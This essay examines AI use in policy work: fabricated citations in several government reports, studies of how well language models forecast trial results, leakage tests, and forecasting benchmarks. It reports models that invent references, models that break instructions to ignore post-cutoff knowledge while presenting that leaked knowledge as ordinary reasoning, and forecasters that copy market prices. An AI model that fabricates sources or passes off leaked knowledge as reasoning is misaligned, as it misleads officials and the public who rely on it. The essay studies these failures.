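| Deloitte's report for Australia | A researcher noticed references to papers that did not exist | Admitted in the revised report |
| Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador | The Independent, a local news outlet, looked for the papers and contacted their supposed authors | Admitted for "a small number of research citations" |
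| US teenage pregnancy rules | A lawyer for the groups suing the department looked up each article | Inferred by the judge, who called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" |

Outsiders found the errors in every case. Malatsi told South Africa's parliament that his department had not noticed the problem until the press reported it, according to TechCabal. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who examined ENISA's reports, said that "all it would have taken was one click".

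A dead link alone is weak evidence, since organisations often move their web pages. One of ENISA's links was stronger evidence because its address, supposedly for a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, contained the name APT29, while Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. In the American report, The Washington Post found the letters "oaicite" attached to some of the web addresses. These letters suggest that someone copied a reference from ChatGPT, but ChatGPT can also give real references, so each one still needs to be looked up.

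Spot checks could easily have missed the invented sources. Suppose that exactly six of South Africa's 67 sources were invented and an official had checked ten at random. The official would have missed all six if they were among the 57 unchecked sources, so the chance of catching at least one was:

1 − (57 × 56 × 55 × 54 × 53 × 52) / (67 × 66 × 65 × 64 × 63 × 62) ≈ 0.64

Someone who checked ten of ENISA's 492 footnotes at random would have had only about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the 26 errors. Checking every reference is practical, though. At two minutes each, South Africa's list would have taken a little over two hours and ENISA's about 16.

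### How often models invent references

Most measurements of how often AI models invent references come from models that are now old. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) cites a 2023 study in *Scientific Reports* in which researchers asked ChatGPT to write literature reviews. Of the references it gave, 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from its successor, GPT-4, were to works that don't exist. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. So only about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors.

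A 2025 experiment in *JMIR Mental Health* found that GPT-4o invented about one in five of its references, and that nearly two-thirds were either invented or inaccurate. It invented references more often on specialised topics than on well-known ones. This matters for a plan to end poverty because there may be hundreds of articles on cash transfers in general but only two or three on how to deliver them in one province of a small country. The official is more likely to get an invented reference when asking about delivery, and is also less likely to know that literature well enough to notice.

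These rates are weak evidence about the models of 2026, many of which can search the web before answering. George recommends that AI research tools take their claims from sources they have retrieved and can link to, and describes this as the design choice most associated with fewer fabrications. Links make it easier to check that a source exists, but the linked page may not support the claim.

### Real sources that mislead

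The groups suing the American health department found real articles that it might have meant to cite in its three misplaced references. Crosscheck reports that one covered sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but the department had cited it for a statement about adolescents' decisions. Another reviewed fertility-awareness methods of family planning, but the department had cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. Neither article would have supported the policy even if the department had named the right journal.

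News articles about invented sources can have similar problems. iAfrica reported that Deloitte had refunded $290,000 of the $440,000 it charged Australia. Paoli's article gives $290,000 as the price of the whole report. In 2025, 440,000 Australian dollars were worth roughly 290,000 US dollars, so iAfrica probably mistook the converted price for the refund. An AI system that cited iAfrica for the size of the refund would be correctly quoting a real source for a number that is probably wrong.

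In a study for the research institute RAND, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a set of claims about published policy reports and asked several AI systems how faithful each claim was to its source. They used six categories of truthfulness, rather than only true or false, to see how the systems handled unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions.

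The systems chose the right category between 48% and 54% of the time, well above the 17% or so expected from random guessing among six categories. Some of the mistakes may also have been mild. For example, a system that calls a partly inaccurate claim false would still have warned the reader. Abdurahaman and colleagues call the results preliminary. They tested basic versions of the systems without special tools for the task, and they suggest that newer reasoning models might do better. Until someone shows that they do, a ministry could use a second model to decide which citations to read first, but a person should still read them.

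The researchers also tried using AI to write the test claims. The systems struggled to produce complex, high-quality ones, and people had to correct or refine much of the output.

Summaries often mislead by leaving out the limits of a result. Suppose a paper includes the sentence "Among 900 widows in two coastal districts, a monthly grant raised food spending by 12% after one year." An AI system might shorten this to "Cash grants raise food spending by 12%." The short version leaves out who took part, where they lived and how long the trial lasted. Changing "raised" to "raise" also turns one trial's result into a general rule. If the plan then says, "Governments should use cash grants to reduce hunger", it adds a recommendation the trial did not test. For each general statement, an official can catch most of these changes by asking who took part in the study, where and for how long.

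Even an accurate summary of a study misleads if the study is unusual. Suppose that in seven similar trials, cash grants cut extreme poverty by 25%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 5%, 3% and 0%, an average of 9%. A plan that cites only the first trial accurately reports a real result but promises nearly three times the average effect. The official can't discover this from that trial's report and has to find the other six. Trials with disappointing results are sometimes hard to find because nobody published them. Systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every study that meets criteria they set in advance, can save much of this work.

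### Does a false citation make the advice wrong?

Deloitte's Canadian firm told Fortune that it "firmly stands behind" its recommendations and that the corrections "do not impact the report findings". The revised Australian report included a similar assurance. An immigration white paper that South Africa's Cabinet approved in April 2026 also listed apparently invented references, but the country's Department of Home Affairs similarly said that the text was "not materially affected", according to iAfrica's *Two South African Home Affairs Officials Suspended After AI Hallucinations Found*.

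This defence is partly right, since smoking causes cancer even if someone cites an invented study to prove it. Home Affairs has the best case for it, because its first review suggested that someone had generated the suspect references after the text was written, and the text did not cite them. The department also said that the white paper still reflected the government's position, a claim that no study could disprove.

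The defence is weaker for the report on Newfoundland's health workers. If a conclusion about cost-effectiveness depends on a paper that doesn't exist, someone has to find real evidence for the conclusion or remove it. The defence is weaker still for the American rules, because the law reserves three-quarters of the programme's money for copying projects that rigorous studies have already proved effective. The department itself had also written of a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy.

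A useful test is to delete the invented sources and check what still supports each recommendation. If no recommendation changes, either other evidence supported them all or they were never based on evidence. The organisation that wrote the report should be able to show which by naming the other evidence.

Invented sources are better evidence of how people produced a document than of whether its advice is right. At a minimum, nobody opened those sources before publication. People who skipped a check that takes a minute probably also skipped slower ones, such as comparing sources with the text or looking for contrary studies. That is a reason to recheck the whole document, including claims with real references, but not to assume that every claim is false. In ENISA's report, about 95% of the footnotes were not among the errors.

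A reference list without errors is limited evidence of careful work, because software can remove dead links and replace invented articles with real ones on the same topic without anyone reading them. The list would then pass a quick check that the sources exist, but the claims in the text might have no more support than before.

Some governments have changed their rules. iAfrica reports that Canada now requires companies bidding for contracts to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning" and reserves the right to assess the risks before or after awarding a contract. South Africa's Home Affairs department promised to add AI checks and declarations to its approval process. It also hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

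Disclosing the use of AI helps officials decide where to look, but it doesn't show whether a source is real. Deloitte could have declared its use of AI in advance and still delivered the same references. George proposes that governments audit citations before publishing research, much as they audit accounts before publishing budgets, and points out that academic publishers already screen references automatically. An audit could also require the drafter to record which passage supports each claim and who read it. A reviewer could then compare each claim with its passage in a few minutes instead of searching a 500-page report.

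## Can an AI predict what a policy will do?

The ministry's plan includes a claim that a grant of $20 a month would cut a district's extreme poverty rate by a quarter. That claim may be wrong even if every source in the plan is real. Unless someone has already tried the grant in that district, the figure is a prediction of what a trial would find. A trial would take two years, but the budget may be due next month.

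The ministry's trust in the number should depend partly on how well the model predicts trial results in general. Researchers can already test this by giving the model the plans of trials whose results came out after its training, then comparing its predictions with those results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested six language models this way, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

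### From trial plans to scored forecasts

Many economists publicly register a trial before they have its results. The registration describes the treatment, the participants and the outcomes to be measured, and some researchers add a pre-analysis plan, a longer document that sets out the statistical analysis. Registration is mainly meant to stop researchers from measuring ten things and reporting only the one that worked. But because a registration describes a trial without revealing its results, it can also be used to test forecasts.

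Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, looked for registered studies whose first public results came out in 2026. Of 100 candidates, 39 met her conditions on when the results came out and how detailed the plan was. Researchers had assigned the treatment at random in 37 of them. The topics included tutoring software in India, savings and health in Kenya, and smartphone bans in schools.

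Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into questions with numerical answers, and GPT-6 Astra checked the questions for duplicates and unclear units. Neither model received the finished papers. One question was by how many percentage points a pricing scheme would change the probability that a shop visitor would buy something. The forecasting models then received the plans and questions, but no results or web access, and gave an average forecast and a range for each question.

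Only about one question in ten reached the final analysis.

| Step | Questions left |
| --- | --- |
| Questions drawn from the plans of 39 papers | 14,103 |
| The paper reported a matching result | 5,307 |
| The result could be put in SD units | 3,171 |
| The result was a treatment effect | 3,068 |
| The match was close enough | 1,519 |
| After removing 60 questions on how effects vary with a continuous trait, such as age | 1,459 |

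Most questions dropped out because the paper contained no single number that answered them. Reviewers checked the matches without seeing the forecasts, so they could not drop a question because its forecast was bad. The final 1,459 questions came from 36 papers. Vivalt scored each model only on papers that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. For Astra, that date is 30 April 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers.

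### How close the forecasts came

Vivalt used the mean squared error, which works like the Brier score but for effects measured in standard deviations instead of probabilities. She averaged the squared errors within each paper and then across papers, so a paper with 319 questions counted the same as a paper with one. The table gives the scores for the 21 papers.

| Forecaster | Cutoff | Mean squared error |
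| --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict zero | – | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | – | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 |

Astra's squared error was 0.0213, about 47% lower than the 0.0400 from predicting that no treatment has any effect, and about 39% lower than the error from giving every treatment the average effect in the other papers. Squaring makes these improvements look larger than they are in ordinary units. Taking square roots gives errors of about 0.15 SD for Astra, 0.20 SD for predicting no effect and 0.19 SD for predicting the average effect, so Astra's error was 27% lower than the first alternative and 22% lower than the second.

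Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the reported effect, and the average miss was 0.098 SD. These errors are small, but so were most of the effects. A rule that always predicts zero misses by exactly the size of the effect, so its score of 0.0400 means that a typical effect was only about 0.20 SD. Because even a forecast of zero would usually be close, comparing Astra's forecasts with simple rules is more informative than looking at Astra's raw error.

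Small effects can't explain the whole result, though. Four papers in the larger sample came out in January 2026, too early for Astra's test but not for GPT-5.5's. Vivalt's averages imply that the typical effect in those four was about 0.58 SD and GPT-5.5's typical error was about 0.17 SD. Always answering zero would have given a typical error of about 0.58 SD, but four papers is a very small sample.

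These errors are easier to judge in percentage points of poverty. For a yes-or-no outcome such as being below the poverty line, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people below the line. If 60% of the district would be poor without the grant, the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 49 percentage points, and the promised cut from 60% to 45% is an effect of 0.31 SD. Astra's median error would be 2.6 points and its average error almost 5 points, or about 100,000 people in a district of two million. That is accurate enough to distinguish the promised 15-point cut from no effect, but often not from an 11-point cut.

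Some of the measured error comes from chance in the trials themselves, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect would usually miss the reported one slightly. If f is the forecast, τ the true effect and SE the standard error of the trial's estimate, the expected squared gap is:

(f − τ)² + SE²

Vivalt subtracted the second part for the 538 of 862 questions where she had a standard error. Astra's error on those questions fell from 0.0236 to 0.0145. With the same correction, the error was 0.0383 for predicting zero and 0.0323 for predicting the average effect. Astra's advantage therefore grew, with an error 62% lower than predicting zero and 55% lower than predicting the average effect.

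An official could instead average the results of earlier trials of the same policy. Vivalt tested this method on trials from her 2020 study and, after rescaling them to effects of similar size, got an error of 0.0352. Astra's error was lower, but with such different samples, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained only 65.3% of results. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so readers can use the width to help judge which forecasts to trust.

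A ministry could use the ranges to decide what to test. Suppose one programme has a forecast of 4 points with a range of 3 to 5, and another has a forecast of 3 points with a range of −4 to 12. The first looks better for immediate use, but a trial of the second could reveal a much larger gain. Vivalt found that choosing the top tenth of effects by the upper end of the range, instead of by the average forecast, would change 21% to 40% of the choices. However, the upper end can also be high only because the planned trial is small and its result will be noisy.

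### When the model has already seen the answer

A model can "predict" the results of an old trial if they were in its training data. This flaw, called leakage, could have produced Astra's score without any skill. If Astra had known the exact results of 10 of the 21 papers and answered zero for the other 11, its error would have been about 11/21 × 0.0400, or 0.021, which is almost the same as its actual error.

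Economists often test a forecasting method on past years. For example, they give it data up to 2010 and have it forecast 2011. This works for a statistical formula that uses only the data it receives. But a language model trained in 2025 has already processed articles about 2011, and the researcher can only instruct it not to use them.

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared ChatGPT's simulated forecasts of past US inflation with its live forecasts. The simulated forecasts were about as accurate as existing benchmarks, but the live ones, made before anyone knew the inflation figures, were "largely inaccurate and stale".

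Leakage is one explanation for the gap, and stale training data may be another. A model's training data include a great deal about the economy of 2010, but may include nothing about the months just before a live forecast. A simulated test can therefore overstate a model's forecasting ability even if the model never uses the answer.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), economists at the Bank of Russia, devised a way to check whether a model ignores information from after a given date when told to. They wrote pairs of prompts. In one pair, both prompts gave the same figures for the US interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%), asked for the interest rate a year later, and told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. The first prompt gave the current date as 15 May 2005, and the second gave it as 15 February 2030. A model that followed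 the instruction would be working from the same information both times, so its forecasts should match.

They repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version of a prompt. All three models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth. The mismatches were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–09 and the 2020 pandemic. When the prompt gave the figures for November 2008 with the real date, the models usually treated the economy as entering a recession, but with the fake date they gave more weight to the risk of inflation.

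DeepSeek's explanations for 2008 often read like ordinary reasoning from the three figures, so someone who saw only the real-date answer would have had little reason to suspect it. A more obvious case came from a second version of the test, in which the models could use everything up to the forecast date but nothing later. Forecasting from 15 August 2008, when oil prices had only just begun to fall, Qwen3 cited their "sharp drop" in late 2008 and early 2009.

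Eliseev and Seleznev point out that a failed test does not prove leakage, because a model may react to the date itself. Some of Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the month in the prompt. The researchers therefore measured how much forecasts changed between different future dates. These changes were usually much smaller than the differences between forecasts made with real and fake dates. They describe their results as preliminary and did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

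Vivalt used results that came out after each model's training cutoff, to avoid testing models on findings already in their training data. Findings can circulate before a paper does, so she also searched seminar abstracts, slides, authors' web pages and news reports, and excluded any paper whose results had been disclosed earlier. She then asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers she kept but some for papers she had excluded, which suggests that asking can catch at least some leaks.

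Two other results make heavy leakage unlikely. Opus 4.6's training data ended in August 2025, at least eight months before the 21 papers came out, yet its error was only slightly higher than Astra's. Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to almost half of them, and the models still forecast the rest more accurately than the average effect did. A model that had seen 10 results and predicted zero for the others would have failed that check. Leakage from a conference talk that revealed only the direction of an effect would be harder to detect.

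Some plans contained explicit hints about the results. The plan for a study of nursing home admissions included racial gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points from a pilot. That study and one on Brazilian newspaper subscriptions, whose plan also described a pilot, supplied 594 of Astra's 862 questions. When Vivalt left out every paper with pilot findings, 251 questions from 18 papers remained. Astra's error on these was 0.023, compared with 0.044 for predicting zero and 0.038 for predicting the average effect, so its advantage hardly changed.

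### Where prediction is weaker

Two other research teams tested older models on larger collections of experiments. One team, led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, published its results in *Nature* in July 2026. It used 70 US survey experiments with more than 119,000 participants. In a survey experiment, researchers might show groups of people different messages about climate policy and compare their answers. GPT-4 received profiles of invented participants, including their age, education and party, and simulated their answers, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated groups' answers.

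In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested a GPT model on 276 experiments on real-life behavior from leading economics journals. For each finding, the model received the experiment's design and chose between the real conclusion, its opposite and a statement that there was no relationship. For one experiment, the options were that housing vouchers reduce employment, increase it or have no relationship with it.

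| Study | Type of study | Model | Measure of success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vivalt | 21 economics papers, mostly on randomised trials | GPT-6 Astra | Squared error of the effect's size | 47% lower than predicting zero |
| Ashokkumar and colleagues | 70 US survey experiments | GPT-4 | Correlation between predicted and real effects | Strong, but the predicted effects were about twice too large |
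| Chen and colleagues | 276 field experiments | A GPT model | Share of correct choices from three options | 78% |

A model's predictions can correlate strongly with real effects and still be far off in size. If three messages change opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice the real effect. The economist Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, points out that such a model can identify the better of two messages without showing whether the difference is tiny or transformative. A ministry could use it to choose between leaflets but not to set a budget, because a programme with half the predicted effect costs twice as much for each person it lifts out of poverty.

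This bias seems to have been smaller in Vivalt's test. When one of Astra's forecasts was 0.10 SD higher than another, the reported effect was on average about 0.09 SD higher. The newer model may explain the difference, but Vivalt also used different studies and asked the model to forecast the effect directly instead of simulating participants.

Random choice would score 33%, compared with Chen and colleagues' figure of 78%. Journals tend to prefer experiments that found an effect, so someone who never chose "no relationship" could probably beat 33% without knowing any economics. The researchers also removed the numbers from the conclusions. "Job training increases income by 30%" became "Job training increases income", so the test treated increases of 0.3% and 30% alike.

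Leakage is a bigger concern here than in Vivalt's test, because the experiments appeared between 2000 and 2024 and many were probably in the model's training data. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a separate check on experiments from 2024. They also discarded 377 conclusions that another model had extracted from the papers, because these were incomprehensible or did not appear in the papers.

The 78% is an average across conclusions. The model was right almost every time on 71% of them and wrong almost every time on 18%, so asking again about one it got wrong would usually have produced the same wrong answer. In Vivalt's test, too, forecasts from repeated identical requests had an average correlation of 97%. If an official asks five times and gets the same number, that shows the model is consistent but doesn't show that the number is right.

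The failures were concentrated on topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that what appears to be another version of the study, with 319 experiments, found weaker performance on gender and in non-Western settings. The weakness in non-Western settings is serious for advice on extreme poverty, which is mostly in Sub-Saharan Africa. Ashokkumar and colleagues also found some differences in accuracy among Americans, with better predictions for white and Republican participants.

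GPT-4 was also much less accurate on 15 larger studies that Ashokkumar and colleagues used as a second test. Combining its predictions with people's forecasts still worked better than using either alone.

Averages for a whole population are easier to predict than differences within it. *The AI interviewer* describes a test in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor. A ministry is asking about an interaction when it asks whether a grant helps widows more than young men, or works better near a market.

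Accuracy also varies by outcome. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) compared language models with statistical models trained on a long-running survey of American households. The language models contained considerable information about some economic variables and much less about others. A model's good record on school attendance would therefore be weak evidence that it can forecast household income.

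### From one grant to a whole country

The ministry could copy Vivalt's method for the grant in one district. It would specify the amount, the recipients, the comparison villages, the outcome and the date, and ask several models for an average forecast and an 80% range. Studies with longer plans tended to get better forecasts, so detail seems to help, although those studies may have been easier to predict for other reasons. If the models forecast a fall of 9 points with a range from 2 to 17, the promised 15 points would be possible but optimistic, and the ministry could ask what evidence supports it.

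Vivalt argues that such forecasts can be useful even if they are less reliable than a trial, because officials often have no trial to consult. The forecasts need only be better than the guesses officials would otherwise make. That is plausible, but she did not collect officials' guesses about the same trials, so we don't yet know whether the forecasts are better. She also warns that well-described studies may be the easiest to forecast, and her scores cover only questions answered in the published papers.

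Her evidence supports forecasts for specific interventions of the kind researchers already study. A plan to end extreme poverty in a whole country is much less specific, and the models have no comparable record of forecasting the results of such plans. Judging by their titles, the 36 papers include one on maths lessons in Sierra Leone and another on HIV medication, but none on a programme to transform a national economy. Nobody can score a model on national plans in the same way, because no registry holds hundreds of them with results due next year.

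The effect can also change when a programme covers the whole country. The district trial compares villages that share an economy and a government. If every village received the grant, food prices and wages could change, and the government might have to raise taxes to pay for it. An accurate forecast of the trial would not include these effects.

The ministry also cannot add up forecasts for the separate parts of a plan, because those parts may help the same people. Suppose the plan contains ten measures, and a model correctly forecasts that each would lift 5% of the population out of poverty if the government adopted it alone. Together they might lift 50% if each helped different families, or only 5% if they all helped the same ones. Testing each measure separately would not show how much the groups overlap.

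## Can forecasts about the next ten or twenty years be checked now?

Nobody can yet score the ministry's forecast for 2030 or the rewritten promise about 2035. But AI systems have also made forecasts on shorter-range questions whose answers are now known, and their accuracy has improved quickly.

### The short-range record

ForecastBench is a public test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated statistics such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Entrants give probabilities, which are graded using a measure based on the Brier score once the outcomes are known.

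The benchmark also compares AI systems with 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. The AI systems of 2026 face different questions, which could be easier or harder, so the organisers adjust the scores for difficulty. On a market question, they subtract the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market price implies 70%, a forecaster states 80% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

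The claim that AI has caught up comes from *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. Comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. These results fail to show a difference in accuracy, but that doesn't prove the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

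On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first time the institute had seen an AI system do so. The institute cautioned that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that the statistical method linking them to today's questions becomes less reliable over time. It also considered the results more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI surpassing them.

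Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and had little chance to update, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. The company also doubts that the market questions require much judgement. One of the institute's examples was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

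Good Judgment also objected that the AI systems might be copying the market's price, which entrants see in the question. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

### How much comes from the market price?

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) used 423,396 forecasts on market questions to compare 527 entries with the market. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some of the 527 would look skilled by luck.

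Two entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), came close. About 90 entries could plausibly have had no real advantage or disadvantage, and roughly two of those would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance alone. But other people had singled out these two before the analysis, so they weren't chosen just for having the luckiest results. A small real advantage over the market seems plausible for both.

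The test was also slightly harder than Dominus's summary suggests, because the scores compare entrants with the price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown, which was ten days older. The later price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so some entrants who narrowly lost may have improved on the price they saw. In a simpler comparison of published scores, 75% of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than someone who copied the price from the question.

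The institute ran its own basic models on the same questions with and without the market price. On an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models lacked the search tools of the best entrants, so the figures understate what a system like Cassi's could do without the price. But they show that a good score on market questions can depend heavily on other people's forecasts. A ministry that asks a model about its own poverty rate in 2035 will rarely have a market price to give it.

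### Newer comparisons with people

The platform Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters who answer the same questions in the same season, so the human baseline is current. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Good Judgment cited these contests in July as evidence that professionals led "by a large margin", but the latest results no longer support that claim.

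On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. So the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people at forecasting questions that resolve within months. Newer human forecasts have not restored a clear human lead, though Good Judgment's complaint about the 2024 baseline was reasonable.

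### Does the skill last for decades?

The Hindustan Times also cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Skilled forecasters can therefore predict further ahead, but 300 days is still far short of ten or twenty years.

Evidence on forecasts over longer periods is scarce because researchers don't want to wait decades for results and gamblers don't want to wait that long for a payout, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. The essay mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, which were made by people, not AI systems.

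In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts gave probabilities for the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster on the topics where specialists had no short-run advantage.

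That last result gives some support to using short-range records, since skill may fade more slowly on topics where it shows up early. But the researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change, so "no change" was usually the right answer. Poverty rates change every year, and harvests, wars and prices affect them.

A short test can also miss an error that becomes important later. Suppose a model forecasts that poor households' income will grow by 2% a year, but it grows by 1%. After one year, the forecast is only 1% too high, which is hard to distinguish from noise. After ten years, it is 10% too high, and after twenty, 22%. A household on $2.60 a day would reach $3.17 after ten years in the forecast, but only $2.87 in reality, which is still below the poverty line.

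Random errors in yearly growth forecasts partly cancel out over time, but a consistent bias accumulates. If the errors are independent and typically 1 percentage point a year, the typical error in total growth over ten years is √10, or about 3.2 points. If the forecaster is 1 point too optimistic every year, the error is about 10 points. A forecaster can therefore score well on next year's growth and still be badly wrong about 2035.

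The promise to end poverty is also conditional, because it applies only "if funders pay". Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts the author interviewed expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new benchmark is due within months.

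Causal questions are harder still. A forecast of poverty in countries that adopt cash grants may be accurate only because better-run countries tend to adopt them. The institute is testing whether AI systems can distinguish cause from correlation with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened. They don't yet know how well results from the game apply to real economies.

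Forecasts about what AI will do for poverty also depend on how fast AI improves, which good forecasters have predicted poorly. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench by 2028, and the median expert said 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Five months later, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, a slightly different milestone but earlier than either forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts see this as one large correlated mistake, while others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical rates works badly in this field.

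### What happened to earlier poverty projections

Some of the World Bank's past poverty projections can now be checked against later estimates. In October 2015, with the year nearly over, the Bank projected that 9.6% of the world's population would be in extreme poverty that year, using a line of $1.90 a day. In 2018, with more surveys available, it put the 2015 rate at 10.0%, a difference of about 34 million people.

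A larger error came with the pandemic. Before it, the Bank had expected the poverty rate to fall to 7.9% in 2020. In 2022, it estimated that the 2020 rate had been 9.3%, although it had changed the poverty line by then. The Bank's figure for 2018 was 8.6%, so a forecast of no further progress would have been closer. Economists could hardly have foreseen when the pandemic would come, but some large shock is likely over ten or twenty years, and a central projection that leaves shocks out will tend to be too optimistic.

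Targets differ from forecasts because people set them partly to encourage effort. The United Nations aimed to halve the 1990 poverty rate by 2015, and the world reached that goal in about 2010, with much of the fall in China. In 2013, the World Bank adopted its goal of reducing extreme poverty to 3% by 2030, and in 2015 the UN's members agreed to end it everywhere by the same date.

In *How Long Will It Take to Lift One Billion People Out of Poverty?* (2013), the economist Martin Ravallion calculated that the developing world could lift that many people out of poverty by about 2025–30 if it kept up its progress since 2000. If countries outside China returned to their slower growth of the 1980s and 1990s, it would take another 50 years or more. Both projections extended past trends.

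Progress then slowed. In 2024, the Bank projected a poverty rate of 7.3% for 2030 at the $2.15 line, more than twice its goal. Raising the line to $3.00 the following year therefore made the miss larger but did not cause it. An AI system that had read the 2013 forecasts would have found plenty of support for the optimistic path. Asking it where its growth assumption came from would have revealed more than asking how confident it was.

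### Checking whether the numbers fit together

We can test forecasts before their outcomes are known by checking whether they contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that global extreme poverty will first fall below 3% by the end of 2035, but in a separate conversation gives a 50% chance that this will first happen by the end of 2040. The two forecasts can't both be right, because anything that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2040.

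A bettor could profit from the mistake if the model had to trade at its own probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the target is met by a given date. The bettor sells the model a 2035 ticket for 60 cents and buys a 2040 ticket from it for 50 cents, gaining 10 cents up front.

| When the target is first met | Bettor receives for the 2040 ticket | Bettor pays for the 2035 ticket | Total profit |
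| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of 2035 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| From 2036 to 2040 | $1.00 | Nothing | $1.10 |
| Later or never | Nothing | Nothing | $0.10 |

The bettor makes at least 10 cents whatever happens to poverty. This works only if the forecasts are about when the rate first falls below 3%. A 60% chance that the rate will be below 3% in 2035 is compatible with a 50% chance that it will be below 3% in 2040, because poverty can rise again.

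In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used tests like this on tasks where people can't easily tell the right answer. They found that GPT-4's forecasts of sports records sometimes went both up and down over time, although the record time for a race can only go down. Other checks test whether the probability stays the same when a question is reworded, or whether the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%.

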